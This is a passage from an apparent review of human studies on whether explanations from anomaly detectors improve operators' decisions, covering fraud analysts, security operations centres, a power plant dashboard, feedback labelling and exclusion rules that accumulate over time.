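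The result is encouraging, but it may depend on the exclusion of two participants. The researchers recruited 66 people online and analysed 43. They excluded four for finishing in under a minute, 17 for failing comprehension questions, and two as statistical outliers. Both outliers came from the group with explanations, and Schemmer and colleagues do not say which measure made them outliers. If each had judged only two of the eight anomalies correctly, including them would lower that group's average to about 66%, and the difference between the groups would no longer be significant in an ordinary t-test (p ≈ 0.08). Even with the exclusions, the 95% interval for the improvement is wide, from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

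Half of the anomalies in the experiment were relevant, a far higher proportion than most operators see. Suppose 8 of 100 alerts are real, and operators judge real and false alerts as accurately as the participants did on average. Without explanations, they would recognise 4.4 of the real alerts and mistake 41 of the false ones for real. With explanations, they would recognise 5.6 and mistake 27. They would make about 14 fewer unnecessary checks but still dismiss about 30% of the real alerts.

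### Can people predict the detector?

*Anomaly Detection in Online User Review* (Kumar, Netha and colleagues, 2024) describes a study with 241 participants that also used an autoencoder. The autoencoder learns what normal reviews of an Amazon product look like, then flags reviews that are irrelevant or too generic to be useful. An explanation lists words common in normal reviews of the product. One review of a chocolate bar counts as normal because it contains such words or close synonyms, while another counts as anomalous because it contains none.

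The study compared three explanation techniques by measuring whether participants could reproduce the program's classifications and how useful they found the explanations. Neither result can show whether explanations improve decisions. For example, someone who learns that a mill detector flags every stop can predict all its alerts, including those at planned stops, without necessarily recognising that the alerts at planned stops are false alarms.

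The explanations also come from a separate count of words, while the autoencoder works on numerical representations of whole reviews. A participant could therefore fully understand an explanation and still be wrong about why the autoencoder flagged the review.

### Explanations that mislead inspectors

Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, counted how often explanations misled people. They showed 32 graduate students and researchers pictures of products, each with a system's verdict and explanation. Participants indicated whether the verdict seemed correct and whether the explanation helped. When a participant found an explanation at least partly helpful, the researchers called it *effective* if the participant was right about whether the verdict was correct, and *misleading* if the participant was wrong.

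The three systems produce explanations in different ways. CONVAD, the researchers' own system, first checks an image for named features, such as "hole" or "uneven tone", and calculates its verdict mainly from those. AnomalyGPT and Anomaly-OV use language models to describe what they detect.

| System | Rated fully helpful | Effective | Misleading | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONVAD | 55.6% | 73.5% | 3.1% | 23.5% |
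| Anomaly-OV | 59.2% | 60.7% | 11.7% | 27.6% |
| AnomalyGPT | 33.2% | 33.2% | 18.4% | 48.4% |

Participants rated Anomaly-OV's explanations fully helpful slightly more often than CONVAD's, even though Anomaly-OV's misled people almost four times as often. A team that selects a system by asking users which explanations helped could therefore choose the more misleading one.

The figures don't isolate the quality of the explanations, however, because the systems also differed in how often they were right. If participants found every explanation helpful and believed every verdict, the share of misleading explanations would equal the system's error rate. A system that was wrong 3% of the time would then mislead people in 3% of cases, however bad its explanations were. A fairer measure would be the share of wrong verdicts that people believed. The study also had no group that saw verdicts without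 explanations, so it can't show whether any of the three systems was better than a verdict alone.

Only part of this evidence comes from unsupervised detectors. AnomalyGPT uses pictures of normal products for comparison, and Anomaly-OV needs no pictures from the task. Stropeni and colleagues trained versions of CONVAD with and without real defects but do not say which version the participants saw. Researchers can count misleading explanations the same way for any detector, provided they know the ground truth.

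### SHAP explanations for alerts

Weerts and colleagues tested whether explanations improve people's decisions in two experiments with supervised classifiers and 159 participants, mostly students. Participants saw only alerts, which were cases the classifier had labelled positive, and decided whether each label was correct.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, using five facts from census records. They saw each of ten alerts first with only the classifier's confidence, then with a SHAP explanation added. Accuracy was 59% without the explanation and 61% with it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.35). A further test ruled out a difference of more than 5 percentage points in either direction. Self-rated effort, measured on other alerts, was also practically the same with and without the explanation.

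The second experiment used 13 facts about school pupils and asked 57 people whether the classifier was right that a pupil would pass mathematics. The explanations again made no significant difference to their accuracy. This result is weaker evidence, because the 95% interval runs from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6.

Participants did use the explanations. In 5 of the 14 cases in the second experiment, the explanations seemed to change which facts people considered. For one pupil, 2 of 20 people without an explanation mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 who saw an explanation that gave it a large weight. In written reflections from the first experiment, participants said they took an explanation that matched their intuition as a sign that the alert was correct. When an explanation seemed odd, they mentally adjusted the classifier's confidence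 up or down.

The explanations drew attention to neglected facts and prompted people to question the classifier, as their advocates expect, but did not make the final judgements more accurate. An unsupervised detector's explanation could fail in the same way, since drawing operators' attention to a different reading helps only if that reading distinguishes real events from false alarms.

### The same fraud analysts in two experiments

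The most realistic evidence comes from three professional fraud analysts who took part in two experiments for a large online retailer. A supervised classifier scored each purchase's fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The retailer's system automatically approved low-risk purchases and declined high-risk ones, and analysts mostly reviewed those in between.

Jesus and colleagues, in *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (2021), reported a statistically significant gain in accuracy and attributed it to the explanations. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the job. Jesus also co-authored the second study.

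| Feature | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50% | 15%, as in real reviews |
| Measure of success | Correct and incorrect decisions | Money lost through wrong decisions |
| Choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Purchases per display | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Meaningless explanations for comparison | No | Yes |

The new measure of success takes account of the value of each purchase and the cost of each type of error. A legitimate sale counts as four times its value, because the customer will probably return. Declining it costs 0.8 times its value, because some customers pay another way and few leave for good. Approving a fraud costs three times its value. The share of possible revenue that the analysts lose, called percent dollar regret, is therefore

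regret = (0.8 · legitimate sales declined + 3 · frauds approved) / (4 · all legitimate sales)

where each term is a sum of dollar values. If every purchase had the same value, approving everything would give a regret of about 13%. It would also be right 85% of the time, which is more accurate than the analysts were with any display. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well they did their job.

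The analysts first worked with the raw purchase data, then with the risk score added, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations came from LIME and from TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, two methods for classifiers built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six most important features, in green if they suggested a legitimate purchase and red if they suggested fraud. Another display listed features picked at random, and a further one listed irrelevant details, such as the last digits of an internet address.

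| Display | Regret | Time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 77% | 49% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82% | 49% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 82% | 38% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 81% | 41% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83% | 39% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 83% | 39% | 1.2% |
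| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 s | 81% | 30% | 1.6% |

The score made analysts faster, but adding an explanation slowed them down, and the slowdown was significant for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. The times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated purchase, but the slowdown doesn't depend on it. Without the penalty, analysts took about 38 seconds with the score alone and 42 to 49 seconds with genuine explanations.

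None of the explanations significantly improved regret, accuracy or any other measure of decision quality. Decisions were similar whether the explanations were genuine or made of random features. This comparison separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having one on the screen.

The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of explanations on fraud detection. Each display covered only about 75 frauds. The share caught was 49% with the score alone and 38% with TreeSHAP. The 95% interval for this change runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 5, so explanations could have substantially reduced detection or slightly improved it.

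The order of the displays is another weakness. The analysts saw TreeSHAP explanations first and the meaningless ones last, when the analysts may already have learned to ignore such lists. The researchers also changed several features of the first experiment at once, so we can't tell which change made the earlier benefit disappear.

The finding probably applies in part to unsupervised detectors, because a list of important inputs takes time to read however the detector was trained, and the analysts already had all the underlying data. But an unsupervised detector's score is less informative about fraud than this risk score was, so an explanation might add more, or it might only explain a less useful score.

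### Feeling confident without deciding better

In the same experiment, analysts rated their confidence after every decision. They chose the top rating, "I'm sure", for 12% of decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. Genuine explanations raised that share by more than 10 additional percentage points, even though the decisions did not measurably improve.

Practice alone can't explain the increase in confidence, because confidence fell again when the researchers introduced meaningless explanations. The analysts also rated the available information much lower then, although they still had the same data and score. They could evidently tell plausible explanations from nonsense, but their decisions were much the same with both.

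Raising operators' confidence without improving their accuracy is a problem because people who feel sure have less reason to ask for help. In this experiment, escalation rates did not change significantly, so the extra confidence did no measurable harm. Still, a team can't evaluate explanations by asking operators whether they feel more certain, because confidence can rise when accuracy doesn't.

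*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), which predates modern explanation methods, studied people who searched pictures for camouflaged soldiers with an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, participants distrusted even reliable aids. Telling them why the aid might make mistakes raised their trust in it and their reliance on it, even when the aid did not deserve it. This finding carries over to unsupervised detectors more easily than most because it concerns the reason participants were given rather than how the aid worked. If engineers tell operators that a mill detector raises false alarms when coal quality changes, the operators may forgive the false alarms without becoming better at recognising them.

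Trust can also fall when performance improves. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that selects information for security analysts. Participants made far more correct decisions with it, but their average trust in the explanations fell from 5.23 to 4.95, a difference too small to mean much by itself.

### When explanations increase over-reliance

In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, explanations improved decisions but also led people to abandon correct judgements. The 57 participants all had some experience with AI, and each checked the same 20 verdicts from a supervised detector of attacks on drones. The researchers chose 14 correct verdicts and 6 wrong ones, including wrong verdicts with high confidence and correct ones with low confidence, so that participants could not rely on the confidence score alone.

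One group saw only the verdicts. A second had a dashboard with attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for changing inputs to see how the verdict changed. The third could ask a chatbot, which ran the same tools and summarised the results in plain language. Participants recorded a judgement before and after using their interface, so the researchers could calculate RAIR (how often people switch to correct advice) and RSR (how often they keep a correct judgement against wrong advice).

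| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with the detector | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Neither group clearly outperformed the detector, although their gains in accuracy look large. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 0.70, about the same as the chatbot group. The dashboard group scored 0.74, but with 19 people in the group, that difference could be due to chance. The explanations may have helped mainly by persuading people to agree with a detector that was usually right.

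Participants using the chatbot were also more likely to switch to the detector's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. They gave up 89% of their correct judgements when the detector was wrong, but only 48% of their incorrect ones when it was right. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent language made the advice easier to accept without checking the evidence. The chatbot and dashboard groups gave almost the same trust ratings (4.23 and 4.20), so a questionnaire would not have revealed the difference in behaviour. However, the statistical tests compared all three groups together and did not compare the dashboard directly with the chatbot.

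RSR also covers only part of what people did with wrong verdicts, because it leaves out cases in which someone first agreed with a wrong verdict and later rejected it. If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, we can work out the overall acceptance rates from the published accuracy and agreement. Let w be the share of wrong verdicts that people accepted. With 30% of the verdicts wrong,

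w = (0.3 − accuracy + agreement) / 0.6

This gives the following rates.

| Verdicts accepted | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ones | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong ones | 70% | 70% | 80% |

On this reading, the dashboard was better than its low RSR suggests. It led people to accept more correct verdicts without accepting more wrong ones overall. The chatbot led people to accept more of both, so it helps only if the detector is right often enough. If these acceptance rates stayed the same, people with the chatbot would do worse than people without explanations when fewer than about 37% of verdicts were correct.

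Many unsupervised detectors have an alert precision well below that. Operators would probably become more sceptical as false alarms accumulated, so the 37% is only a rough guide. But a chatbot that makes alerts more convincing is much riskier on a detector with 8% precision than on one with 70%.

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, also found signs that people accept explanations in ordinary language uncritically. Twelve security analysts and 12 students judged alerts with four styles of explanation. They were right 65% of the time with a confidence display alone, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% with a counterfactual, and 82% with a confidence display that they could expand to show a rationale. Counterfactuals took the longest and required the most effort.

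Rajhans, who works for a security company, used advice from a fixed template instead of a working detector. The study had no group without explanations, so it supports some explanation styles over others but can't show that any of them is better than a plain alert.

### Showing less information

Singh and colleagues obtained a large improvement by giving people less to read. Their program, ContextBuddy, learned from simulated analysts which groups of network data are useful for which alerts. Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before, classified four alerts under each condition. In the first condition they saw all the data, and in the second they saw only the data ContextBuddy selected.

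| Measure | All data | Selected data | Selected data, with the option to see more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Time per alert | 187 s | 142 s | 183 s |
| Confidence | 80% | 85% | 80% |

The experiment tests the argument that narrowing down the information helps, one of the main reasons for wanting explanations. It doesn't compare an explanation with no explanation, because both displays included SHAP explanations.

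The evidence is limited because it covers so few alerts. The 13 participants made 52 classifications in each condition. They got 34 right with all the data and 45 right with the selected data. Seven of the 11 additional correct answers came from one kind of difficult case, where the underlying classifier had raised a false alarm. No participant recognised these false alarms with all the data, but 7 of the 13 did with the selected data.

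The benefit disappeared when participants could bring back the hidden data. This condition always came last, so they may have been tired. They were also novices, with little basis for choosing between two conflicting sets of evidence. An experienced operator might use the extra data better, and would probably object to a display that hid it.

ContextBuddy used supervised classifiers and labelled data to learn what to select. A team with an unsupervised detector can't train a selector this way, but it could ask experienced operators which readings they check for each kind of alert and show those first.

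### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than they seem to once we separate systems that suggest an answer from those that leave the question open.

| Task | Detector trained on labels | Participants | System suggests an answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi anomalies | No | 43 online workers | No | 55% | 70% |
| Incomes | Yes | 102 students | Yes | 59% | 61% |
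| Card fraud | Yes | 3 fraud analysts | Yes, as a risk score | 82% | 81–83% |
| Drone attacks | Yes | 57 people with AI experience | Yes | 62% | 74% (dashboard), 71% (chatbot) |
| Network alerts | Yes | 13 people, mostly novices | No | 65% | 87% (selected data) |

The two largest gains came from tasks in which the system did not suggest an answer. The taxi detector flagged every case, storms and holidays alike, so participants couldn't do well by agreeing with it. In the network task, the display presented evidence for and against each type of attack but recommended none. Participants in both tasks had to use the explanation as evidence, whereas people who are shown a recommended answer can treat the explanation as a reason to agree. The five experiments differ in too many ways to prove that this caused the larger gains, but the pattern is encouraging for unsupervised detectors, whose output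 doesn't indicate what an anomaly means.

The participants also differed in how much they could learn from an explanation. Online workers who had never studied taxi traffic did little better than guessing, so they could learn a lot from a line of expected values. The fraud analysts already knew which details of a purchase to look at. Experienced mill operators are probably more like the analysts when a fault is familiar, and more like the online workers when an alert involves an unusual combination of sensors.

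Incentives also differed between the studies, although no experiment varied them. The taxi participants earned a bonus of 12 cents for each correct answer. The fraud analysts received no feedback on their decisions during the experiment, and told the researchers in interviews that feedback was an important part of their normal work. None of the participants faced a plant operator's situation, in which ignoring a real fault can be far worse than spending an hour on a false alarm.

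The most important difference may be whether people could check an explanation against something else they knew. An attribution describes how a detector arrived at its score, and it may sound equally reasonable whether the alert is right or wrong. In the taxi experiment, participants could compare the gap between actual and expected values with patterns they had just learned. A high tip share suggested a storm, and a low one suggested a holiday. The detector lacked this information, so participants learned more by combining it with the explanation than they would have from either alone.

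In the toy mill, an explanation that cites the mismatch between coal feed and motor current shows the operator what to check, provided they have a second current sensor or a record of the last calibration. Without either, they have more detail about the alert but still can't verify it.

### Better explanations and better tests

Supporters of explanations can reply that the disappointing experiments tested the wrong kind. SHAP and LIME produce the same kind of list for every task. The fraud analysts wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen around the relevant data. Amarasinghe and colleagues similarly call for methods designed for particular uses. This is a fair objection to the claim that explanations never help, but tailored explanations still need the same test against a bare alert, and preferably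 against a meaningless explanation too.

Studies can easily leave out the comparison between a prediction alone and a prediction with an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an experiment in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery. They did better with a model's prediction and an explanation than with neither, but no condition showed them the prediction alone, so the prediction might have produced the whole benefit.

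Participants may also have had too little practice. People may need weeks with an explanation before they learn which patterns accompany false alarms. Amarasinghe and colleagues propose training analysts and reviewing their performance before measuring the effect. This would better test how experienced operators use explanations, although operators of unsupervised detectors can learn from practice only when someone finds out what happened.

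### Asking people to decide first

To stop explanations from encouraging blind agreement, designers can also try cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make people think before they accept advice. The best-known version has people record their own judgement before the system reveals its answer. Others delay the answer or require people to look at particular evidence before they can confirm the answer.

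Asking operators to commit to a judgement before they see the detector's output is meant to make them notice any disagreement and look for the reason. Singh and colleagues note that such techniques can reduce over-reliance but may cause under-reliance, particularly among experienced analysts who distrust AI. An operator who has written down "no fault" may defend that answer against a correct alert.

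Asking operators to decide before they use the explanations is unlikely to be enough to prevent over-reliance. Participants in the drone study did this, yet when the detector was wrong, the chatbot group kept only 11% of their correct first judgements. The study had no group that skipped the first judgement, so we can't tell whether over-reliance would have been even worse without it. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stronger measures, such as making operators match the chatbot's claim to a specific trend in a chart when the detector has low confidence, but they did not test them.

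With an unsupervised detector, that trigger would miss false alarms from planned stops, because the detector can give those alarms very high confidence. A better trigger would be the cost of the proposed action. For instance, before stopping a mill, the operator could be required to name one piece of evidence that did not come from the detector, such as an inspection or a maintenance entry.

A complete decide-first design, in which operators judge the readings before seeing any output from the detector, is impossible when the alert prompts them to look. The screen can still hide the score, the explanation and any suggested cause until the operator has looked at the readings and chosen "planned stop", "sensor fault", "blockage" or "don't know". This fits the job well because operators can often identify the cause of an anomaly, which an unsupervised detector can't do.

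If each first judgement takes 30 seconds, an operator with 109 alerts a day spends almost an hour on this extra step. A team could limit the step to alerts that might lead to an expensive action, plus a random sample of the others. The team could use the sample to check whether operators change their minds more often when the detector is right than when it is wrong.

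## Running a detector in a plant or a security operations centre

A plant or a security operations centre may run the same detector for years while staff change its threshold, display and training data, whereas people in an experiment judge a fixed set of cases in perhaps an hour. A careful team starts with a silent trial, sets a threshold that fits the time it has for checking alerts, chooses a display, collects feedback, retunes the detector and audits it regularly. Most field studies have examined only one or two of these steps, and several used supervised detectors or hand-written rules.

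### Silent trial

During a silent trial, the detector scores live data, but only the engineers see its alerts. Since no operator acts on an alert, a fault develops as it would have without the detector, and the engineers can later compare the alert with what happened in the plant to tell whether it was correct. They should still warn the control room if an alert suggests danger, even though they can then no longer use that case to evaluate the detector.

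*Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (Risca, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) tested four unsupervised detectors on electrical readings from a Jacquard loom. The data covered about 260,000 events and three periods with known faults. The loom often stands idle, and a detector may flag the change from weaving to idling as an anomaly. To prevent these false alarms, the researchers added a rule that suppresses alerts when the loom carries no load.

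Even with that rule, the best detector had an AUC of 0.98, while the other three had AUCs of 0.46, 0.12 and 0.08. The two worst usually gave faulty readings lower scores than normal ones, so most of their alerts would have been false alarms. All four are established methods, and a team that installed one without a trial would have had no warning that it might perform this badly.

A live trial may be too short to include any faults. If a mill averages four serious faults a year, a three-month trial has a 37% chance of containing none. Replaying ten years of old data from the same mill would test the detector on about 40 faults, if repair records show when they happened. LEAG, which runs the Boxberg power station, gave Dix and colleagues ten years of control-system data from one unit, more than three terabytes.

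The detector must not train on the periods later used to test it. *Evaluation Methodology for Network Anomaly Detection* (Anjum, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, advises keeping each fault episode entirely in either the training data or the test data. Neighbouring readings are so similar that splitting them at random makes the test too easy.

The detector is not ready for operators if it scores known faults no higher than ordinary days, or if most of its alerts come from start-ups and idle periods. A trial that covers only steady running can miss the second problem.

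### Threshold and alert budget

An alert budget is the number of alerts a team can investigate properly in a day. To set one, the team needs to know how long a check takes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 security analysts half an hour to triage six cases, and most said this was too short. In an earlier study they cite, analysts took a median of ten minutes per alert, although they had to think aloud, which slows people down. At ten minutes each, 109 alerts a day would take about 18 hours.

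Four or five operators at a time run the unit at Boxberg, and they describe a good shift as one in which little happens. They have time to check alerts on a quiet shift, but a disturbance brings more alerts and more other work. An alert budget based on an average day will therefore allow too many alerts when operators are busiest.

The budget should count episodes, because a fault that lasts an hour can produce 60 alerts if the detector scores the mill every minute. Once the team has found a threshold that fits the budget, it can replay known faults to see how many the detector would miss. Suppose the detector catches 30 of 40 faults from the past ten years at that threshold and 36 at a lower one. The manager who sets the staffing level can then see that the higher threshold means fewer checks but six more missed faults.

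A higher threshold also delays alerts. If a clogging mill's anomaly score rises by 2 an hour, raising the threshold from 10 to 16 delays the alert by three hours. Anjum points out that an alert is a miss in practice if a user has already reported the problem. The draft therefore calls for reporting the share of episodes detected within a time limit that the operator chooses. It also calls for reporting the whole distribution of delays, because an average can hide a few very late alerts.

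One operator at Boxberg suggested adding a threshold line to the screen and an alert when the score crosses it. Each user could adjust the line, because some operators want earlier warnings than others. But the same reading could then raise an alert on one shift and not on the next, which would make the alert history hard to interpret. To avoid this, the system could apply the personal setting only to notifications and log every score above a fixed, lower threshold.

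If the alert budget is too large for the team, unopened alerts pile up, or operators close alerts within seconds of opening them. If operators keep raising their thresholds, they are probably trying to correct the budget themselves.

### The explanation display at Boxberg

Dix and colleagues built their dashboard around an autoencoder trained on data from normal operation. An operator picks a part of the plant, sees its anomaly scores over time, and selects an anomaly to examine. The dashboard offers five kinds of explanation.

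| Explanation | How the dashboard produces it | Operators' response |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past anomalies | Groups anomalies that have similar errors across the sensors | Helpful above all when someone had already found the cause |
| Sensor contributions | Shows each sensor's share of the reconstruction error in a ring chart | Most helpful, with the highest rating from all operators |
| Actual and expected trend | Plots a sensor's readings against the values the autoencoder rebuilt | Mostly "absolutely helpful" |
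| Related alarms | Lists the control system's own alarms from the same period | Very or extremely useful |
| Text summary | Fills in a template with the other results | Not rated, because the researchers added it later |

In September 2023 the researchers interviewed five operators during a training day at LEAG's simulator. The operators ranged from trainees with a few months' experience to people who had worked at the plant for 40 years, and included both control-room and field staff. After a group presentation, each operator had an interview of about 15 minutes and rated the parts of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful").

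The operators liked the chart of sensor contributions because it would help them decide where to send a field operator. They valued the trend comparison because their current screens don't show a sensor's configured limits next to its readings, and looking them up takes many steps. The researchers had doubted that the alarm list would add anything, since the control system already displays every alarm, but operators said that finding the relevant ones takes time they may not have.

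They also agreed that the system may alert them but must never intervene by itself. They wanted to decide whether an anomaly was real before anyone acted. This is sensible for a detector that can't tell a breakdown from a planned stop.

The study measured how helpful operators found the dashboard, not whether it led them to correct decisions. The operators didn't judge any test cases, and none had used the dashboard on a shift because it ran only on exported data. The product-inspection study by Stropeni and colleagues showed that high ratings are weak evidence of better decisions.

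The chart and the trend comparison both depend on the autoencoder's reconstructed values, so a faulty sensor can make a healthy one look faulty. To find out how often this happens, a team can record which sensor the chart ranked first and where the field operator found the fault.

Wording can mislead too. The text summary labels a score "very high" if it is above a 75th-percentile threshold. If that percentile is calculated over all scores, a quarter of normal running would be labelled "very high".

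### What security analysts wanted from SHAP and LIME

For *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people from one security operations centre. They showed each person an alert from a hand-written rule and a similar one from a neural network, first without an explanation and then with explanations from SHAP and LIME. The explanations listed the three most important inputs and described what they meant. The neural network was a supervised classifier trained on labelled traffic.

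Participants said the explanations drew their attention to inputs they would not have thought to check, and one expected this to speed up the work. But the explanations were not enough for them to decide what to do about the alert, and overall they saw no time advantage over the rule-based alert. They also could not see how to influence the network's future predictions.

The researchers had planned to hide the model's details from analysts, but reconsidered after many participants asked to understand the model itself, not only the reasons for a single alert. Participants also wanted to know how often alerts of the same type had been right, what earlier investigations had found, and where the sensor was in the network.

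These wishes probably apply even more to unsupervised detectors, which have no labelled attacks to learn from. Like the LEAG study, these interviews recorded opinions and did not test decisions. Both studies support showing sensor contributions as a starting point for an investigation, alongside the outcomes of similar alerts.

### Operators' verdicts as labels

The Boxberg dashboard has buttons for confirming or rejecting an anomaly and a field for notes. The researchers planned to retrain the detector on this feedback. The feedback feature worried the operators most. They feared that "chronic dissenters" would reject everything and the system would learn to stop showing real anomalies. They liked the notes, which resembled their shift books, but expected different people to record conflicting causes for the same anomaly.

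Even conscientious operators may supply poor labels, as Moosmann and colleagues found at a security operations centre in the German-speaking region. In April 2025 they gave 12 full-time analysts six cases based on real alarms the centre had raised weeks earlier. The analysts, who had access to their usual tools, decided whether each case was a real security problem and explained why in their own words.

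| Case | Real problem? | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Valid explanations (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | No | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted traffic from developers | No | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's server | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | No | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated packets on unstable Wi-Fi | No | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script, quarantined | Yes | 10 | 4 |

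The verdict was right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83%. The researchers report that only 22 of those 60 came with a valid explanation, although their counts for the individual cases add up to 23. The 83% is less impressive because four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who called every case a false alarm would have scored 67%.

The researchers judged each explanation partly by whether it would help another analyst, and rejected answers that only copied the alarm's name or stated that everything was normal. Some analysts may have understood a case but explained it badly, since they rarely have to write such explanations. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted good explanations. The best performers compared several log fields and looked up the machines in the centre's asset database. Many participants complained that information was missing, but nearly all of it was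 in the logs or that database.

Ground truth was uncertain even for the researchers. One table in the paper lists the Windows connectivity check as a false alarm, while a footnote calls it a true alarm because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' accuracy falls to 75%.

The alarms came from the centre's standard rules. An unsupervised detector would probably make the task harder, because its alerts don't name a suspected attack. The study therefore gives good reason not to treat an operator's verdict as ground truth.

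Suppose a detector raises 109 alerts a day, 9 of them real, and operators judge 83% of both kinds correctly. They confirm about 7.5 real alerts and 17 false ones, so alert precision calculated from their verdicts is 22% instead of the true 8%. Operators also reject about 1.5 real alerts a day. If the engineers add all rejected cases to the training data as normal, they will mislabel more than 500 real events a year.

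A verdict without a valid reason also doesn't show engineers what to change. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed the developers' traffic, but only one gave a valid explanation. A filter based on one of the other answers might have suppressed alerts for the wrong traffic.

A better form would ask for the verdict, the cause and the evidence separately, and allow "don't know" as an answer. The team should treat a verdict as ground truth only if an inspection or repair later confirms it, and as an opinion otherwise. To check how reliable these opinions are, the team can occasionally give several operators the same resolved alert and count how often they disagree.

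### Turning feedback into rules

*From Explanation to Action* (Ding, Seleznev and colleagues, 2023) presents ALARM, a framework that uses analysts' findings without retraining the detector. The unsupervised detector xStream flags unusual transactions. ALARM then estimates which inputs made each one unusual and groups transactions with similar explanations, so an analyst can judge a whole group at once.

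If the group turns out to be fraud, ALARM proposes rules that describe it, such as an account balance within a certain range. The analyst can edit a rule and see its coverage (the share of the group it catches) and its purity (the share of ordinary cases it does not flag). The finished rule goes into a database used to screen future transactions. If a rule proves wrong, someone can delete it without affecting xStream.

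Three fraud analysts from the US bank Capital One tried ALARM on simulated bank data. They took about 6 minutes to write a rule with it and 8 minutes with their own tools, and the rules were of similar quality. But they used their own tools first, apparently on the same group of anomalies, so practice may explain some of the difference in time. Some analysts were reluctant to trust the proposed rules and preferred to write their own. Analysts similarly told Alahmadi and colleagues that they respected alarms from their own rules more.

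High purity can also be misleading, because a rule with 99% purity still raises about 100 false alarms in 10,000 cases. This problem was hard to see in the bank's card data, because 82 of the 374 transactions were actual or attempted fraud.

Risca and colleagues let experts adjust more of the system. Their program combines the scores of the four loom detectors and learns surrogate rules that approximate the combined score. Experts can change the weight of each detector, delete rules that describe harmless conditions and refine the others. The combined score reached an AUC of 0.995, compared with 0.977 for the best single detector. xStream, which ALARM uses, was the worst of the four on the loom, although Ding and colleagues cite independent tests in which it did well.

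After the first fault, an expert kept a rule for very high current with a drop in voltage. After the second, the researchers added a rule for very high current with a distorted waveform. The two rules fitted the third fault without changes. This is encouraging, but it rests on only one new fault, and the study didn't test whether other experts would have edited the rules the same way.

Both rules also require very high current, so neither would catch a fault that occurs at lower current. A team that replaces its unsupervised detector with such rules gives up the chance of finding unfamiliar faults. ALARM avoids this by running the rules alongside the detector.

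### Exclusions that accumulate

Feedback can also lead a system to raise fewer alerts. An exclusion is a condition under which a detector or rule raises no alert, such as the rule for an idle loom. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traces exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of hand-written rules for detecting attacks.

Each exclusion can be reasonable when somebody adds it. For example, one rule raised an alert whenever someone deleted an important scheduled task. Microsoft Defender upgrades also delete and re-create such tasks, so a maintainer made the rule ignore tasks deleted by machine accounts. The rule contains no instruction on when to review that exclusion.

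Over the nine years, maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up with more exclusions and 37 with fewer. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. At these rates, a team that adds ten exclusions a month would have about 320 in force after three years.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because people review a rule when it raises too many alerts, and an exclusion stops those alerts. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Exclusions also lasted about as long on rules that were the only ones covering an attack technique as on rules with alternatives. The first group contained only 71 exclusions, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

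The numbers come from a program that compares successive versions of each rule. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83% of the exclusions the program identified. SigmaHQ serves many organisations, so its rates may not match a single team's. Its rules also don't learn from data, but an exclusion placed on top of an unsupervised detector removes alerts in the same way, and with them the same reminder to review it.

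Retraining the detector on rejected alerts may be worse than writing exclusion rules, because it leaves engineers with no list of exclusions that they can read and delete. If they add planned stops to an autoencoder's training data, it may also learn to reconstruct breakdowns that resemble planned stops, and so fail to flag them.

Some exclusions are riskier than others. An attacker without special privileges could meet 64% of SigmaHQ's file-path exclusions just by choosing a suitable file name or location. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend starting a review with exclusions that are both broad and easy to meet, which made up 12% of the total. The 18% that are narrow and require special privileges can stay.

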